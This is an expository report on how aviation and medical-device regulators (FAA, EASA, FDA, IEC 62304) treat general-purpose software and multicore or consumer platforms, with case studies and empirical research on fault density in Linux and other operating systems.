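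The FAA's multicore guidance, AC 20-193, is nearly identical to the AMC 20-193 that EASA adopted in 2022, according to Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for aircraft. It applies when a processor has at least two active cores and the hardware or any of the software is at Level A, B or C. The FAA expects applicants at Levels A and B to:

- document the chip, its active cores, its settings and the software it runs;
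- identify every channel through which programs could interfere, and verify the measures that prevent or limit any harmful effect;
- show that the programs' combined worst-case demand does not exceed the chip's capacity;
- show that every program works and finishes on time with everything running in the final configuration;
- test the exchange of data between programs, including those on different cores;
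- detect failures inside the chip and contain them within the equipment, perhaps with an independent "safety net" outside the chip (an idea close to run-time assurance).

Level C applicants can skip the capacity and failure-handling items. They can also skip the interference analysis if the aircraft's safety analysis does not call for robust partitioning, but then they have to test all the programs together.

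Applicants who demonstrate robust partitioning of both resources and time may test each application and measure its worst-case execution time separately from the others. Cores may still slow each other down under robust partitioning (VanderLeest and Wright, *Robust partitioning for multicore systems doesn't mean freedom from interference*, 2022), but the applicant must limit the slowdown so that no partition exceeds its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. The FAA prefers tests on the real chip to simulation, because interference arises in proprietary mechanisms that a simulator may not reproduce.

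The guidance does not cover operating systems that move running programs from core to core, as phone and desktop operating systems do. It also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once. The FAA says industry and regulators do not yet know enough about certifying it.

### Is a partition as good as a separate box?

Rushby's "gold standard" for partitioning requires a partitioned computer to contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and every message travels on its own line. Developers cannot test on an ideal system, so he also gives a version they can use, which requires software in one partition to behave and perform the same regardless of what software in other partitions does, except for the effects of messages that functions are meant to exchange. If that holds, a supplier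 can test an application on the real platform with the other partitions empty. EASA similarly expects IMA applicants to show isolation equivalent to that of a federated design.

Functions that share hardware can fail together. EASA's concerns about IMA include failures that disable several functions at once and design errors that affect several identical modules. Rushby accepts that partitioning does not protect against a failed processor. It is meant to control the extra hazard that sharing creates, and a function with its own processor would also stop if that processor failed. Designers handle hardware failure by running the functions on several processors.

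Suppose each processor has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in any hour, and losing two particular functions together would be catastrophic. If the functions run on separate processors, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the 10⁻⁹ limit. If they share one processor, the chance is 10⁻⁵, or ten thousand times the limit. Adding a second shared processor, with each able to run both functions, reduces the chance to 10⁻¹⁰ again. Both functions then remain available after one processor fails, whereas with separate processors one function would be lost.

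This calculation assumes that the processors fail independently. If 1% of failures came from a design flaw that stopped both at once, the joint rate would be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. Separate computers could share a flaw too, but in federated aircraft each function typically had a different kind of computer. Partitioning can come close to Rushby's standard for faults in the applications, but it protects much less against flaws in the platform. Using one well-tested platform everywhere may make such flaws rarer, but each one can affect more functions.

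### Tablets in the cockpit

An electronic flight bag is a device, often a consumer tablet, that replaces pilots' paper charts, manuals and calculation tables. Regulators restrict what pilots may use the device for instead of requiring DO-178C evidence for its operating system.

The FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) sorts applications by how their failure would affect safety. Type A applications have no safety effect if they fail. Type B applications, such as aeronautical charts, have at most a minor effect if they fail, and may replace paper that the rules require on board. Neither type may replace required installed equipment. Airworthiness rules do not apply to the tablet that runs these applications, but they do cover the aircraft's mounts, power supplies and data connections. The airline must check that the tablet does not interfere with the radios, that its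 battery is safe, and that it keeps working after a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

A tablet counts as an electronic flight bag only while it displays an approved application. If the pilot opens personal email, the tablet becomes an ordinary personal device. The FDA has a similar rule for phone lights.

The FAA also limits what a Type B application can do. An application that calculates take-off performance may interpolate between figures in the approved flight manual but may not extrapolate beyond them. If the manual gives a take-off distance of 1,800 metres at 20 °C and 1,900 metres at 30 °C, the application may return 1,850 metres at 25 °C. If the manual's figures stop at 40 °C, the application should give no answer at 45 °C. A tablet may show the aircraft's own position only if an installed display also shows it, and the tablet should remove the position symbol within three seconds of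 losing the signal.

Airlines must control and test operating system updates before using them in flight, and make sure other applications on the tablet do not disrupt the approved ones. An airline that gives up paper must also ensure a flight bag failure does not leave the crew without required information. A second tablet helps if one breaks, but both may fail if they run the same faulty software, as happened to pilots at one airline in 2015.

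The European rules are similar. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2019) requires commercial airlines to obtain approval before using Type B applications. The European definition of these applications, which the *EFB approval checklist* (2026) from North Macedonia's CAA reproduces, also excludes any application that duplicates a required system, and it considers the effects of misuse as well as malfunction. In the UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.141(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)*, malfunction or misuse includes human errors that stem from the design and could reasonably be expected in service.

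In March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340-500 struck its tail and overran the runway while taking off from Melbourne. According to *Electronic Flight Bag (EFB)*, an aviation safety reference page, the crew had entered incorrect data into the flight bag's performance calculation and so set too little thrust. The FAA still allows take-off calculations as a Type B application, a category for software whose failure is classed as minor. That classification makes sense only if the crew can be relied on to catch a wrong entry, because the application's input checks will not catch a wrong weight that looks plausible.

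## How do medical device rules treat general-purpose software and phones?

The FDA lets device makers build on general-purpose software that they did not write and often cannot inspect, provided they take responsibility for how it behaves in the device. The agency reviews the medical function and considers the underlying phone or operating system only where it could affect that function. The FAA treats pilots' tablets similarly, but restricts them to functions whose failure would have at most a minor effect. The FDA sets no such limit and accepts ordinary operating systems as the platform for some functions whose failure could seriously injure a patient.

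### Building on software the maker does not control

The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) states that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software gives up control over the software's development and maintenance but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness. The guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

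The maker of a phone-based dose calculator would first describe the phone's operating system: its exact version and patches, the hardware it needs, its design limits and why it suits the calculator. The maker would also explain what the operating system does for the calculator, which outside software the calculator exchanges data with, and how to keep wrong versions out. Ideally, the device checks its software at start-up and, if it finds the wrong version, warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state.

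The FDA also asks what prevents people from running other programs, such as games, on the same computer. A maker that supplies the computer can disable its USB ports, but one whose customers use their own phones can do little more than warn them in the manual. If the calculator works with three versions of the operating system, the maker should validate it on all three.

The FDA calls its two levels of documentation Basic and Enhanced. At both, the maker submits the description, a risk assessment, test plans and results, and a list of the component's known defects. At the Enhanced level, for software whose flaws could probably kill or seriously injure someone, the maker also has to show that the vendor's development methods were good enough for this use, perhaps by reviewing the vendor's records, and that the component will still have support if the vendor changes or abandons it. At the Basic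 level, the maker keeps this information on file in case the FDA asks for it. The agency gives three examples:

| Device | Off-the-shelf software | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app that tracks eye movements to help assess concussion | The phone's operating system | Basic | It helps assess a mild injury and does not diagnose it alone |
| Headset that overlays earlier scans on a patient during surgery | The headset's operating system | Basic | It does not directly guide the operation, and the lead surgeon does not wear it |
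| Learned software that screens eye images for retinal disease | Cloud platform and the clinic's operating systems | Enhanced | A false result could probably lead to serious injury |

The level follows from the medical function, so the same operating system could need either set of documents.

Vendors often refuse to show customers how they developed and tested their products. A vendor can instead send this information to the FDA in a confidential master file, which device makers can cite without seeing it. The FDA says a component may be unsuitable if no such evidence is available and the risk that remains after the device maker's safeguards is unacceptable. An infusion pump could therefore use an operating system of unknown quality if a separate circuit reliably stopped the motor whenever the flow rate rose too high.

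### A warning that dates from 1999

The FDA warns that software made for general-purpose computing may not suit a particular device. Vendors design most operating systems for offices and homes, where people tolerate more failures, and add functions for many kinds of customers. The FDA considers that these extra functions, which a medical device typically never uses, make errors more likely. Devices typically need only a user interface and access to the hardware, and smaller operating systems for time-critical work can provide both.

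The agency offers no measurements to support this. It used nearly the same words in the original guidance, which gave DOS and Windows 95 as examples of operating systems (FDA, 1999).

The FDA's grading of risk has changed more. In 1999 it used three "levels of concern": minor if a failure was not expected to cause injury, moderate if it could cause a non-serious injury, and major if it could cause death or serious injury. Risk normally combines the severity of a harm with its probability. But the FDA, like the aerospace industry, concluded that traditional statistics could not estimate the probability of a software failure, so it graded software by severity alone.

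Under the 1999 scheme, a maker could reduce the evidence it had to provide by adding safeguards. The FDA's example was a desktop computer running DOS or Windows that a doctor uses to adjust a pacemaker. The pacemaker's software was of major concern, but the computer's software might be of lower concern if the pacemaker rejected dangerous settings. If the concern remained major despite these safeguards, the maker had to audit the vendor's development methods. The FDA also wanted the risk of off-the-shelf software compared with that of alternatives, such as software written specially for the device.

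The FDA revised the guidance in 2019 to reflect the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that removed some software from the definition of a medical device. In a larger revision in 2023, according to RAPS's *FDA updates off-the-shelf software guidance to reflect least burdensome approach*, the agency dropped the hazard-analysis scheme, with its decision tree and glossary, and asked for a risk management file instead. Makers now set the documentation level before considering safeguards, so adding a safeguard can still make the product acceptable but no longer reduces the paperwork.

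### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. A company's own ten-year-old library can therefore be SOUP if its engineers kept poor records.

For software of any safety class, the maker must record each SOUP component's title, manufacturer and version. For Classes B and C, where a failure could injure someone, the maker must also specify what the component has to do in the device, how well it has to perform, and what hardware and software it needs. If the dose calculator uses one routine from a mathematics library of a thousand, the maker might require that routine to interpolate between measured doses to within 0.1% at depths of up to 40 cm. The maker doesn't have to write requirements for the other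 999 routines or remove them, whereas DO-178C would require one or the other at Levels A to C.

The maker must also read the vendor's published list of faults for the version in use and decide whether any of them could contribute to a hazard. This takes little effort and catches problems that the maker's own tests might miss. But the list contains only faults that somebody has found and the vendor has chosen to publish, and a small vendor may publish none.

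IEC 62304 lets different parts of a product have different safety classes if the maker can segregate them. Otherwise every part inherits the class of the whole. Suppose an infusion pump has one processor that drives the motor and another that runs Linux and records usage for the hospital's accounts. The pump's software is Class C because an overdose could kill. The recorder can have a lower class if the maker explains why it cannot contribute to an overdose. Using two processors that share no resources would support that argument, and the standard gives this arrangement as an example. If the maker later moves the screen on which nurses enter the dose to the Linux processor, the argument fails, because a wrong number on the screen could cause an overdose even if the motor's software works correctly.

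An app's maker has less to work with. On a phone, the operating system keeps programs apart, and that operating system is itself SOUP.

### Reviewing one function of a larger product

A phone sold for general use is not a medical device, but a medical app on it may be. The Cures Act bars the FDA from regulating a product's non-medical software functions as devices just because the product also has a medical function. The agency may still assess how those functions affect the medical one. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) extends this approach to hardware and to medical functions whose risk is too low to require review before sale.

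The maker first asks whether another function could affect the safety or effectiveness of the medical function under review. The two functions might share a screen, processor, memory or code, or one might supply data to the other. If so, the maker then asks whether the effect could be harmful. The FDA recommends separating the medical function from the others as far as possible, for example by partitioning code and data. For security, the maker should assume that somebody might disrupt the medical function through the others, by accident or on purpose.

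One of the FDA's examples is a phone app that looks for skin cancer in photographs of moles. The camera might produce images too poor for a diagnosis, and the phone might be too slow to analyze them. The app's maker therefore submits test results showing that the camera, screen and processor are adequate. The FDA evaluates those results but not the phone itself, and the maker does not have to repeat the phone's electrical safety tests.

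In another example, a cosmetic treatment device sends its settings to a phone app for a doctor to review later. The device cannot transmit while delivering energy, so the app cannot disturb the treatment. The maker records this reasoning but submits nothing about the app.

Makers must assess every effect, but they need to submit only the potentially harmful ones and any benefits they want to claim on the label. A cleared product may therefore contain functions that the FDA has never assessed, and the agency says it will make this clear in its public summary. FDA inspectors can ask for the assessments that makers did not submit. In February 2026 the agency replaced its quality-system rules with the international standard ISO 13485, which it considers substantially similar.

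A phone's owner can install new apps at any time, so nobody can list everything that might run on it. If the medical function and another function share only the platform, the FDA asks the device maker to consider the hazards of running on a general-purpose computer. For example, the maker of a medical calculator app might test what happens when a call interrupts a calculation or the phone runs out of memory. When another function changes, the device maker has to repeat the assessment and may need a new submission if the change could significantly harm the medical function. However, the phone's maker decides when to release updates to the phone's software.

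### When a narrower claim needs more evidence

A maker might expect clearance for a broad use to cover every narrower use within it. The FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) explains why it often does not. If the narrower claim falls within the general use, the maker can rely on substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. If it amounts to a new intended use, the maker needs premarket approval or another route. The FDA gives these examples:

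| General use | Narrower claim | Within the general use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound to evaluate soft tissue | Distinguishing small parts such as tendons and nerves | Yes | It adds no significant risk |
| Ultrasound to evaluate soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | No | A wrong result could delay a biopsy |
| Test for the bacterium *H. pylori* in ulcer patients | The same test in children with ulcers | Yes | Doctors already had experience with it in different age groups |
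| Test for a rare clotting disorder | Predicting strokes in adults without symptoms | No | It could lead to invasive procedures for many more people |
| Destroying tissue in urology with radio waves | Treating prostate cancer | No | Success now means a healthier patient, not just destroyed tissue |

The claims that failed name a disease, and the result would change how doctors treat it. The FDA considers whether the narrower use brings new risks, affects public health much more, or goes beyond what the medical community accepts. It also asks whether the old measures of success still apply and whether the device has become the treatment rather than a doctor's tool. Two smaller considerations are whether the new use depends on an additional product and whether design changes have made the device less suitable for its other uses.

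The agency declined to set a firm rule. It had already let condom makers claim protection against HIV based on the general claim that condoms prevent sexually transmitted disease. The HIV claim named a particular disease, but condoms worked against it in the same way as against other sexually transmitted diseases, had an established safety record and offered a large potential benefit.

Narrowing a product's function makes the engineering evidence easier to produce but can increase the clinical evidence the maker needs. An ultrasound machine that only displays images leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Software that labels a lesion as probably malignant has a narrower function, but its maker has to show that the label is correct.

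### Apple's hearing aid software

In September 2024 the FDA (2024) authorised Apple's Hearing Aid Feature, which the agency describes as the first over-the-counter hearing aid software. It runs on AirPods Pro 2, wireless earphones sold mainly for music and calls. Apple used the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new category for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate (a similar device already legally on the market). The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces as *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)*, describes the agency's review of this narrow function on a consumer platform.

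The claim covers adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss. An iPhone app reads the user's hearing test results and calculates how much to amplify each frequency range. It sends the settings to software in the earphones, which can then work without the phone. The user can adjust amplification, tone and balance.

Apple tested the software and earphones together against the federal limits for over-the-counter hearing aids:

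| Property | Limit | Apple's result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 117 decibels | 105.93 decibels |
| Delay | 15 milliseconds | 3.15 milliseconds (median) |
| Self-generated noise | 32 decibels | 28.20 decibels |
| Distortion | 5% | No more than 1% |

Apple also ran a clinical study of 118 people at three sites. Half used settings from Apple's formula, which they could adjust themselves, and half had an audiologist set up the earphones. After about a month, participants rated the benefit on a standard questionnaire. Apple had specified in advance that the self-fitted group's average could be at most 3 points lower. The self-fitted group averaged 25.5 and the audiologist-fitted group 26.6. The estimated difference was 1.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 2.39, so even the upper end was below 3 points.

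The self-fitted group scored about 1.5 points higher at the largest site but about 3 points lower at the other two, and nobody could explain why. The FDA did not consider this variation between sites clinically significant. The study also provides little evidence about the platform, because both groups wore AirPods. If the earphones were worse than a conventional hearing aid, both groups would have been affected equally. The evidence for the hardware came from the laboratory tests and its record as a consumer product.

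For electrical, battery and radio safety, Apple combined a consumer electronics standard with selected tests from the medical standard. The FDA accepted these along with what it called "vast post-market evidence of safe consumer use", which resembles an avionics applicant's argument from service history. Evidence of past use is convincing for batteries and materials, because their conditions are similar whether the wearer is listening to music or conversation. It would be much weaker for the new amplification software, which Apple tested directly.

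The FDA applied its multiple-function policy to everything else in the earphones. The summary refers to other "known and unknown" audio functions. It concludes that the known ones, apart from those the hearing feature relies on, pose minimal risk, but it reaches no conclusion about the unknown ones.

Any later maker of similar software must state the minimum hardware and software its product needs, explain how the product handles failures in processing sound, and describe every interaction with the platform's other audio functions. In integrated modular avionics, the platform's supplier writes the usage domain and guarantees the platform's behaviour within it, whereas here the software's maker specifies what the software needs from a platform that may have no such guarantee. Apple's case was unusually easy because it makes the phone, the earphones and the hearing software, and can test them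 together before each release.

The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Under the plan, Apple can raise the maximum amplification, widen the frequency range and add settings for particular environments, all within stated limits, without another submission.

Apple's earlier app for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is even narrower. It classifies a 30-second recording from an Apple Watch as atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm or inconclusive. It does not detect heart attacks, and it returns "inconclusive" if the heart beats faster than 120 or slower than 50 times a minute. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics also reproduces, describes a study that enrolled 602 people. Among the recordings it could classify, the app correctly identified 98.3% of those with atrial fibrillation and 99.6% of those with normal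 rhythm.

About half the study participants had atrial fibrillation, a far higher share than among watch owners. Suppose 10,000 people use the app, 1% have atrial fibrillation at the time, and the app can classify every recording. It would correctly identify about 98 of the 100 cases and wrongly flag about 40 of the other 9,900 people, so 29% of its positive results would be false. Offering a test to healthier people through a consumer platform can therefore make a positive result less reliable, even if the software works exactly as it did in the study.

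Apple has continued to seek authorisation one function at a time. The FDA (2025) cleared one Apple function, software that notifies users of possible high blood pressure, as a separate device.

### How the approach differs from avionics

Device and avionics rules differ most in how they treat code the product does not need. The FDA asks device makers to document the risks of the functions they use. Unlike an avionics applicant at Levels A to C, an app developer does not have to trace every line of a phone's operating system to a requirement or measure how much of it the tests cover.

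A device maker can therefore get a product approved to run on a host that has little assurance of its own, if the risk analysis shows that the host's failures will not cause unacceptable harm. This works well when a failure is obvious and the patient has an alternative. For example, a person whose earphones stop amplifying will usually notice and take them out. It works less well when the host fails silently, as when a phone does not sound an alarm, and makers have had to recall some phone-connected products. It is also harder to apply to generative AI devices, because nobody can list all their possible outputs.

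Some of the difference is justified. A faulty flight control program can kill hundreds of people at once, while a faulty hearing aid harms one person. If the FDA demanded Level A evidence for phones, no phone maker would supply it, and people who now buy a cheap hearing aid might go without one.

The FDA also relies more on finding problems after sale. A manufacturer must investigate and report when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA requires the report even if the manufacturer does not know whether the medical function or another part of the product was responsible, so the manufacturer cannot avoid reporting by attributing the problem to the phone.

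These reports depend on someone linking the injury to the software. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year and the product has a million users. If people report one case in ten, the maker hears of one of the ten injuries each year, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. Airlines and accident investigators are much less likely to miss a crash, yet aviation authorities still demand most of their evidence before the aircraft carries passengers.

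## Does breadth make conventional software measurably less reliable?

Broad software usually contains more faults than narrow software because it has more code. But researchers have not shown that it has more faults per line, or that it fails more often at a given job. Components that many products share often have fewer faults per line than code written for one product. The FDA's warning that extra functions make errors more likely therefore has some support for total faults, but much less for the faults a particular device would encounter.

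### What to count

Fault density is the number of faults per thousand lines of code, so multiplying it by the size of the program gives the total number of faults. Only some of these are reachable, meaning a particular product could trigger them. How often the product fails in service depends on how often its users trigger a reachable fault.

Suppose a maker can choose between a broad component of 100,000 lines and a narrow one of 20,000 lines that does the same job, and that both start with 0.5 faults per thousand lines. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) uses that figure as an optimistic density for operating systems, and cites other estimates of 1 to 3 and an average of 6. Even at 0.5, Linux would have had about 13,000 faults in its 26 million lines.

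| | Narrow component | Broad component | Broad component after wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Faults per thousand lines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total faults | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Faults in the 20,000 lines the product uses | 10 | 10 | 2 |

In the last column, other customers have found and reported enough faults to cut the broad component's fault density to a fifth. The totals are then equal, because the broad component is five times as large. If the maker cares only about faults the product can trigger, the broad component is no worse even without this improvement, and with it the product has a fifth as many.

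The last row assumes that the product never runs the other 80,000 lines and that faults are spread evenly. Either assumption may be wrong, because a bug or an attacker might run code that the product does not need, and wide use removes faults mainly from the code that most customers run. Suppose 80,000 popular lines have 0.025 faults per thousand and 20,000 unpopular lines have 0.4. The component still has ten faults in total, but eight are in the unpopular lines, so a product that needs exactly those lines gains little from the component's popularity.

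Service failures are harder to predict from any of these counts, because one fault triggered on every landing matters more than ten that each require a full disk and a leap second. Most researchers have counted faults in source code or failures in artificial tests because those are much easier to collect than records of service failures.

### Linux and its drivers

Much of Linux's breadth is in its drivers, the programs that operate particular devices such as network cards and touchscreens. Linux includes drivers for a huge range of hardware, but any one computer needs only a few of them. Drivers are therefore a sensible place to check whether breadth makes code worse.

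*An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) reports on 21 versions of Linux released over seven years. The researchers used twelve automatic checkers, each of which looked for violations of one rule, such as the rule that code must release a lock after taking it, and found about 1,000 faults. For each rule, they divided the number of violations by the number of places where a programmer could have broken it. Several kinds of mistake were about three times as common in drivers as in the rest of the kernel, and mistakes with locks were almost seven times as common.

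They suggested two explanations. People who write drivers often know the device better than the operating system, so they misuse the system's interfaces. Also, only a few sites have any given device, so most drivers get less testing than the core of the kernel, which everybody runs. Both problems are common in broad software, but a narrow program written by newcomers for a handful of customers would have them too, because they depend on who writes the code and how many people use it.

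Age and size also complicate the comparison. The newest quarter of files had error rates up to twice those of the oldest quarter, and drivers accounted for most of the kernel's recent growth. The largest functions had error rates two to six times those of the smallest. Chou and colleagues examined these factors one at a time, so their figures do not show how much higher the drivers' error rate would be than that of other code of the same age and size.

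They also ran four of the checkers on OpenBSD, another general-purpose operating system, which had far fewer users than Linux. Its error rates were 1.2 to 6 times Linux's.

All these rates divide the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error, which can make tidy code look worse. A program that makes two memory requests and fails to check one has a 50% error rate. A program of the same length that makes 100 requests and fails to check ten has a 10% rate, despite containing ten times as many faults. The checkers also look for simple slips and would miss a badly chosen requirement, the kind of error Rushby considers most important in aircraft.

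### What happened as Linux kept growing

Ten years later, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, repeated the experiment on every version from 2.6.0 (2003) to 3.0 (2011). The original checkers had never been released, so they wrote their own and first tried them on the last version in the earlier study. They found 569 faults there, against 1,025 in the original, but distributed in roughly the same way. Drivers again stood out, with lock mistakes at more than eight times the rate elsewhere.

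The later versions looked very different:

| Versions | Growth in code | Growth in faults | Faults per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.4.1 (1994–2001) | More than 17-fold | More than 33-fold | Roughly doubled |
| 2.6.0 to 3.0 (2003–2011) | 2.6-fold | 1.125-fold | Fell by 57% |

Linux gained functions throughout both periods, but its fault density doubled in the first and fell by more than half in the second, so breadth alone is unlikely to determine fault density. Developers added faults at a growing rate, but their rate of removing them grew slightly faster, and in many versions they removed more than they added. The drivers' fault rate fell to the kernel's average. Palix and colleagues attribute this to the attention drivers received from reviewers, some of it probably prompted by the 2001 study.

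The highest fault rates were now in a holding area for immature drivers, which standard Linux distributions leave out, and in code for particular types of processor. More than 90% of the faults in the processor code were outside the part for the x86 chips used in most PCs. Some of that imbalance is due to the amount of code, since Linux supported 24 types of processor by 2011, but it also fits the idea that faults remain longest in code few people run.

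New functions brought bursts of faults. Btrfs, a file system added in 2009, had 38 of these faults in its second release and six about two years later. Across all the versions, the number of new faults per day closely followed the number of changes to files per day, with an R² of 0.91. Faulty changes also came from less experienced developers, on average, than changes in general. The researchers measured experience by multiplying the number of a developer's accepted changes by the number of days over which they were made. Much of the harm to reliability from adding a function to Linux therefore seems to occur while the code is new and changing, especially if newcomers write it.

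A device maker who validates one version of an operating system and then keeps it for years avoids the faults that come with new functions, but also misses the fixes for old ones. The faults in this study lasted two and a half to three years on average. Those likely to cause a crash or hang in normal use lasted less time, in some cases about a year.

The total number of faults still rose, from 751 to about 845. An engineer who must account for every line, as DO-178C requires at Levels A to C, would have had more faults to find in 2011 than in 2003, and 2.6 times as much code to search.

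### Crashing operating systems on purpose

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Ballista, which calls an operating system's functions with awkward inputs and records any crashes or hangs. It needs no specification of what each function should do, so it is useful for testing off-the-shelf software.

In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) used Ballista to test ten operating systems that implement POSIX, a standard set of functions for Unix-like systems. They prepared a short list of test values for each type of input, such as zero, the largest integer, or a pointer to memory the program had already released. Ballista then called each function with combinations of these values. For the function that reads a file, 13 file descriptors, 15 buffers and 16 lengths gave 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests.

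On every system, at least 42% of the functions failed one or more tests. To compare systems, the researchers calculated the percentage of tests that each function failed and averaged these percentages:

| System | POSIX functions tested | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIX | 186 | 9.99% |
| LynxOS | 223 | 11.89% |
| Linux | 190 | 12.54% |
| Irix | 226 | 12.62% |
| HP-UX | 186 | 13.05% |
| SunOS | 233 | 14.55% |
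| Digital Unix | 233 | 15.07% |
| NetBSD | 182 | 16.39% |
| FreeBSD | 175 | 20.28% |
| QNX | 206 | 22.69% |

These results show that mature commercial products handled bad inputs poorly. They do not show that narrower systems did better, though they are sometimes taken as a warning about general-purpose software. Of the two real-time systems for embedded and industrial uses, QNX had the highest failure rate and LynxOS the second lowest. LynxOS was also one of three systems that a single call could crash completely, which the failure rates do not count. The two systems that offered all 233 functions had roughly average failure rates, while FreeBSD, which offered the fewest, had the second highest. Across the ten systems, the correlation between the number of functions tested and the failure rate is about −0.16, which is negligible in so small a sample.

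In *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) extended the work to 15 systems and looked only at tests with exceptional inputs. In 18% to 33% of these tests, a call ended abnormally, and five systems crashed completely after a single call. Another 6% to 19% of the tests produced no sign of an error. For a medical device, these silent failures may be worse, because a program that receives no warning will keep using a bad value.

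The same group ran more than two million tests on six versions of Windows (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000, *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*). An ordinary program could crash Windows CE, a smaller system for embedded devices, as well as Windows 95 and 98. The larger Windows NT and 2000 did not crash in these tests, but they also came from a different and more robust line of development than Windows 95 and 98, so the result is better evidence about design than about size.

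Kropp and colleagues warn that Ballista does not predict failure rates in normal use. It weights all functions equally, however often programs call them, and ignores defences elsewhere in the system. A real-time system might omit some checks to save time and rely on its applications to supply valid inputs. The maker of a dose calculator that never passes an invalid pointer may not care how the operating system would handle one.

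### Would a smaller kernel have helped?

A microkernel keeps only the most basic services, such as memory protection and messages between programs, in the part of the operating system that has full control of the computer. Drivers, file systems and networking run as separate programs with limited privileges. Linux puts most of these services in the kernel, so a fault in any of them can compromise the whole machine.

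Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 critical security flaws recorded for Linux by late 2017 and asked what each would have done in a system built on a microkernel. Two of the researchers classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They had enough information to classify 112 of the flaws.

| Effect of using a microkernel | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates the flaw | 33 | 29% |
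| Eliminates it if the microkernel has been proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Limits it to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Limits it, but an attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One flaw was in a driver for wireless USB devices. In Linux, an attacker could send a crafted packet and perhaps run code with full control of the computer, but in the microkernel design the attacker would control only the driver. Another flaw, in a phone's touchscreen driver, would have been equally serious in both designs, because the driver could overwrite software that runs before the kernel starts.

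The researchers concluded that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical in an alternative system that had every function Linux has but separated its parts differently. Their result therefore supports partitioning, although it is often cited as evidence for small systems. It also suggests that the harm from an extra function depends heavily on what that function can access.

The comparison also favours the microkernel in some ways. It examines flaws already found in Linux, so it omits any new flaws in the code that would replace it. It assumes an application designed to protect itself from the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files, but most applications are not designed this way. Heiser also helped develop seL4, the verified microkernel that the study uses as its model. And the study covers attacks, in which someone searches for a route to the weak code, whereas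 an accidental failure happens only if the product reaches that code without an attacker.

Real microkernels have had serious flaws too. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes critical vulnerabilities in the commercial systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. He says a conventional kernel is typically a thousand times the size of a microkernel. The small size of a microkernel makes a mathematical proof of the whole kernel practical, and Heiser's group completed the first one for seL4. Such a proof supports narrow code more strongly than any of the fault counts, though it applies only to the kernel and depends on assumptions about the hardware.

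### Faults that need a combination

The number of pairs of functions grows faster than the number of functions, so a broad product could have many faults that appear only when two functions run together. A common example in the Linux studies is a driver that waits for memory to become free while holding a certain kind of lock. A driver may do either one alone, but doing both at once can freeze the computer. This mistake, or a closely related one, accounted for 293 of the 1,025 faults in the 2001 study. Chou and colleagues thought that many developers did not know the rule against it.

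Ballista found similar problems with combinations of inputs. On several systems, the function that writes to a file returned normally if the length was zero, whatever the other inputs were, but crashed if the length was ordinary and the buffer was invalid. A tester who tried the invalid buffer only with a length of zero would have missed the fault.

In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied how many conditions had to coincide to cause reported failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One condition, or two together, could trigger between 70% and 97% of the failures, with medical devices at the top of that range. None of the failures needed more than six conditions.

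This makes combinations easier to test than their number suggests. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two settings. However, the conditions in Kuhn's data were mostly input values and settings, and he did not compare products with few functions to products with many. His work shows that combinations cause some failures, but not how quickly such failures increase as a product grows, which a regulator would want to know before deciding whether to accept another function.

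### Components that many products share

The best evidence for general-purpose components comes from companies that reuse their own code. Ericsson built two large telephone systems from shared components and kept detailed defect reports. In *The Advantages of Reused Software Components*, Bazilchuk and Mohagheghi describe an analysis of more than 13,000 of these reports. One release covered by the study had 470,000 lines of code.

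*An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability* (2004) found that components shared between Ericsson products had fewer defects per line than components written for one product. A larger share of the shared components' defects had the highest severity rating, but fewer of those defects appeared after delivery. The researchers inferred that Ericsson gave priority to fixing shared code. Developers also changed less of the shared code between releases, even though it had to serve more than one product. Larger components had more defects only among those that were not shared.

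A certification engineer should be careful with this result. Ericsson's components served two related products, were written in-house, and had developers who could talk to their users, which makes them very different from a phone's operating system. The shared and unshared components also did different jobs, and a component that changes less tends to have fewer new faults whether or not anyone reuses it. Shared components benefit from having their faults fixed first, but a company could give a narrow component the same priority.

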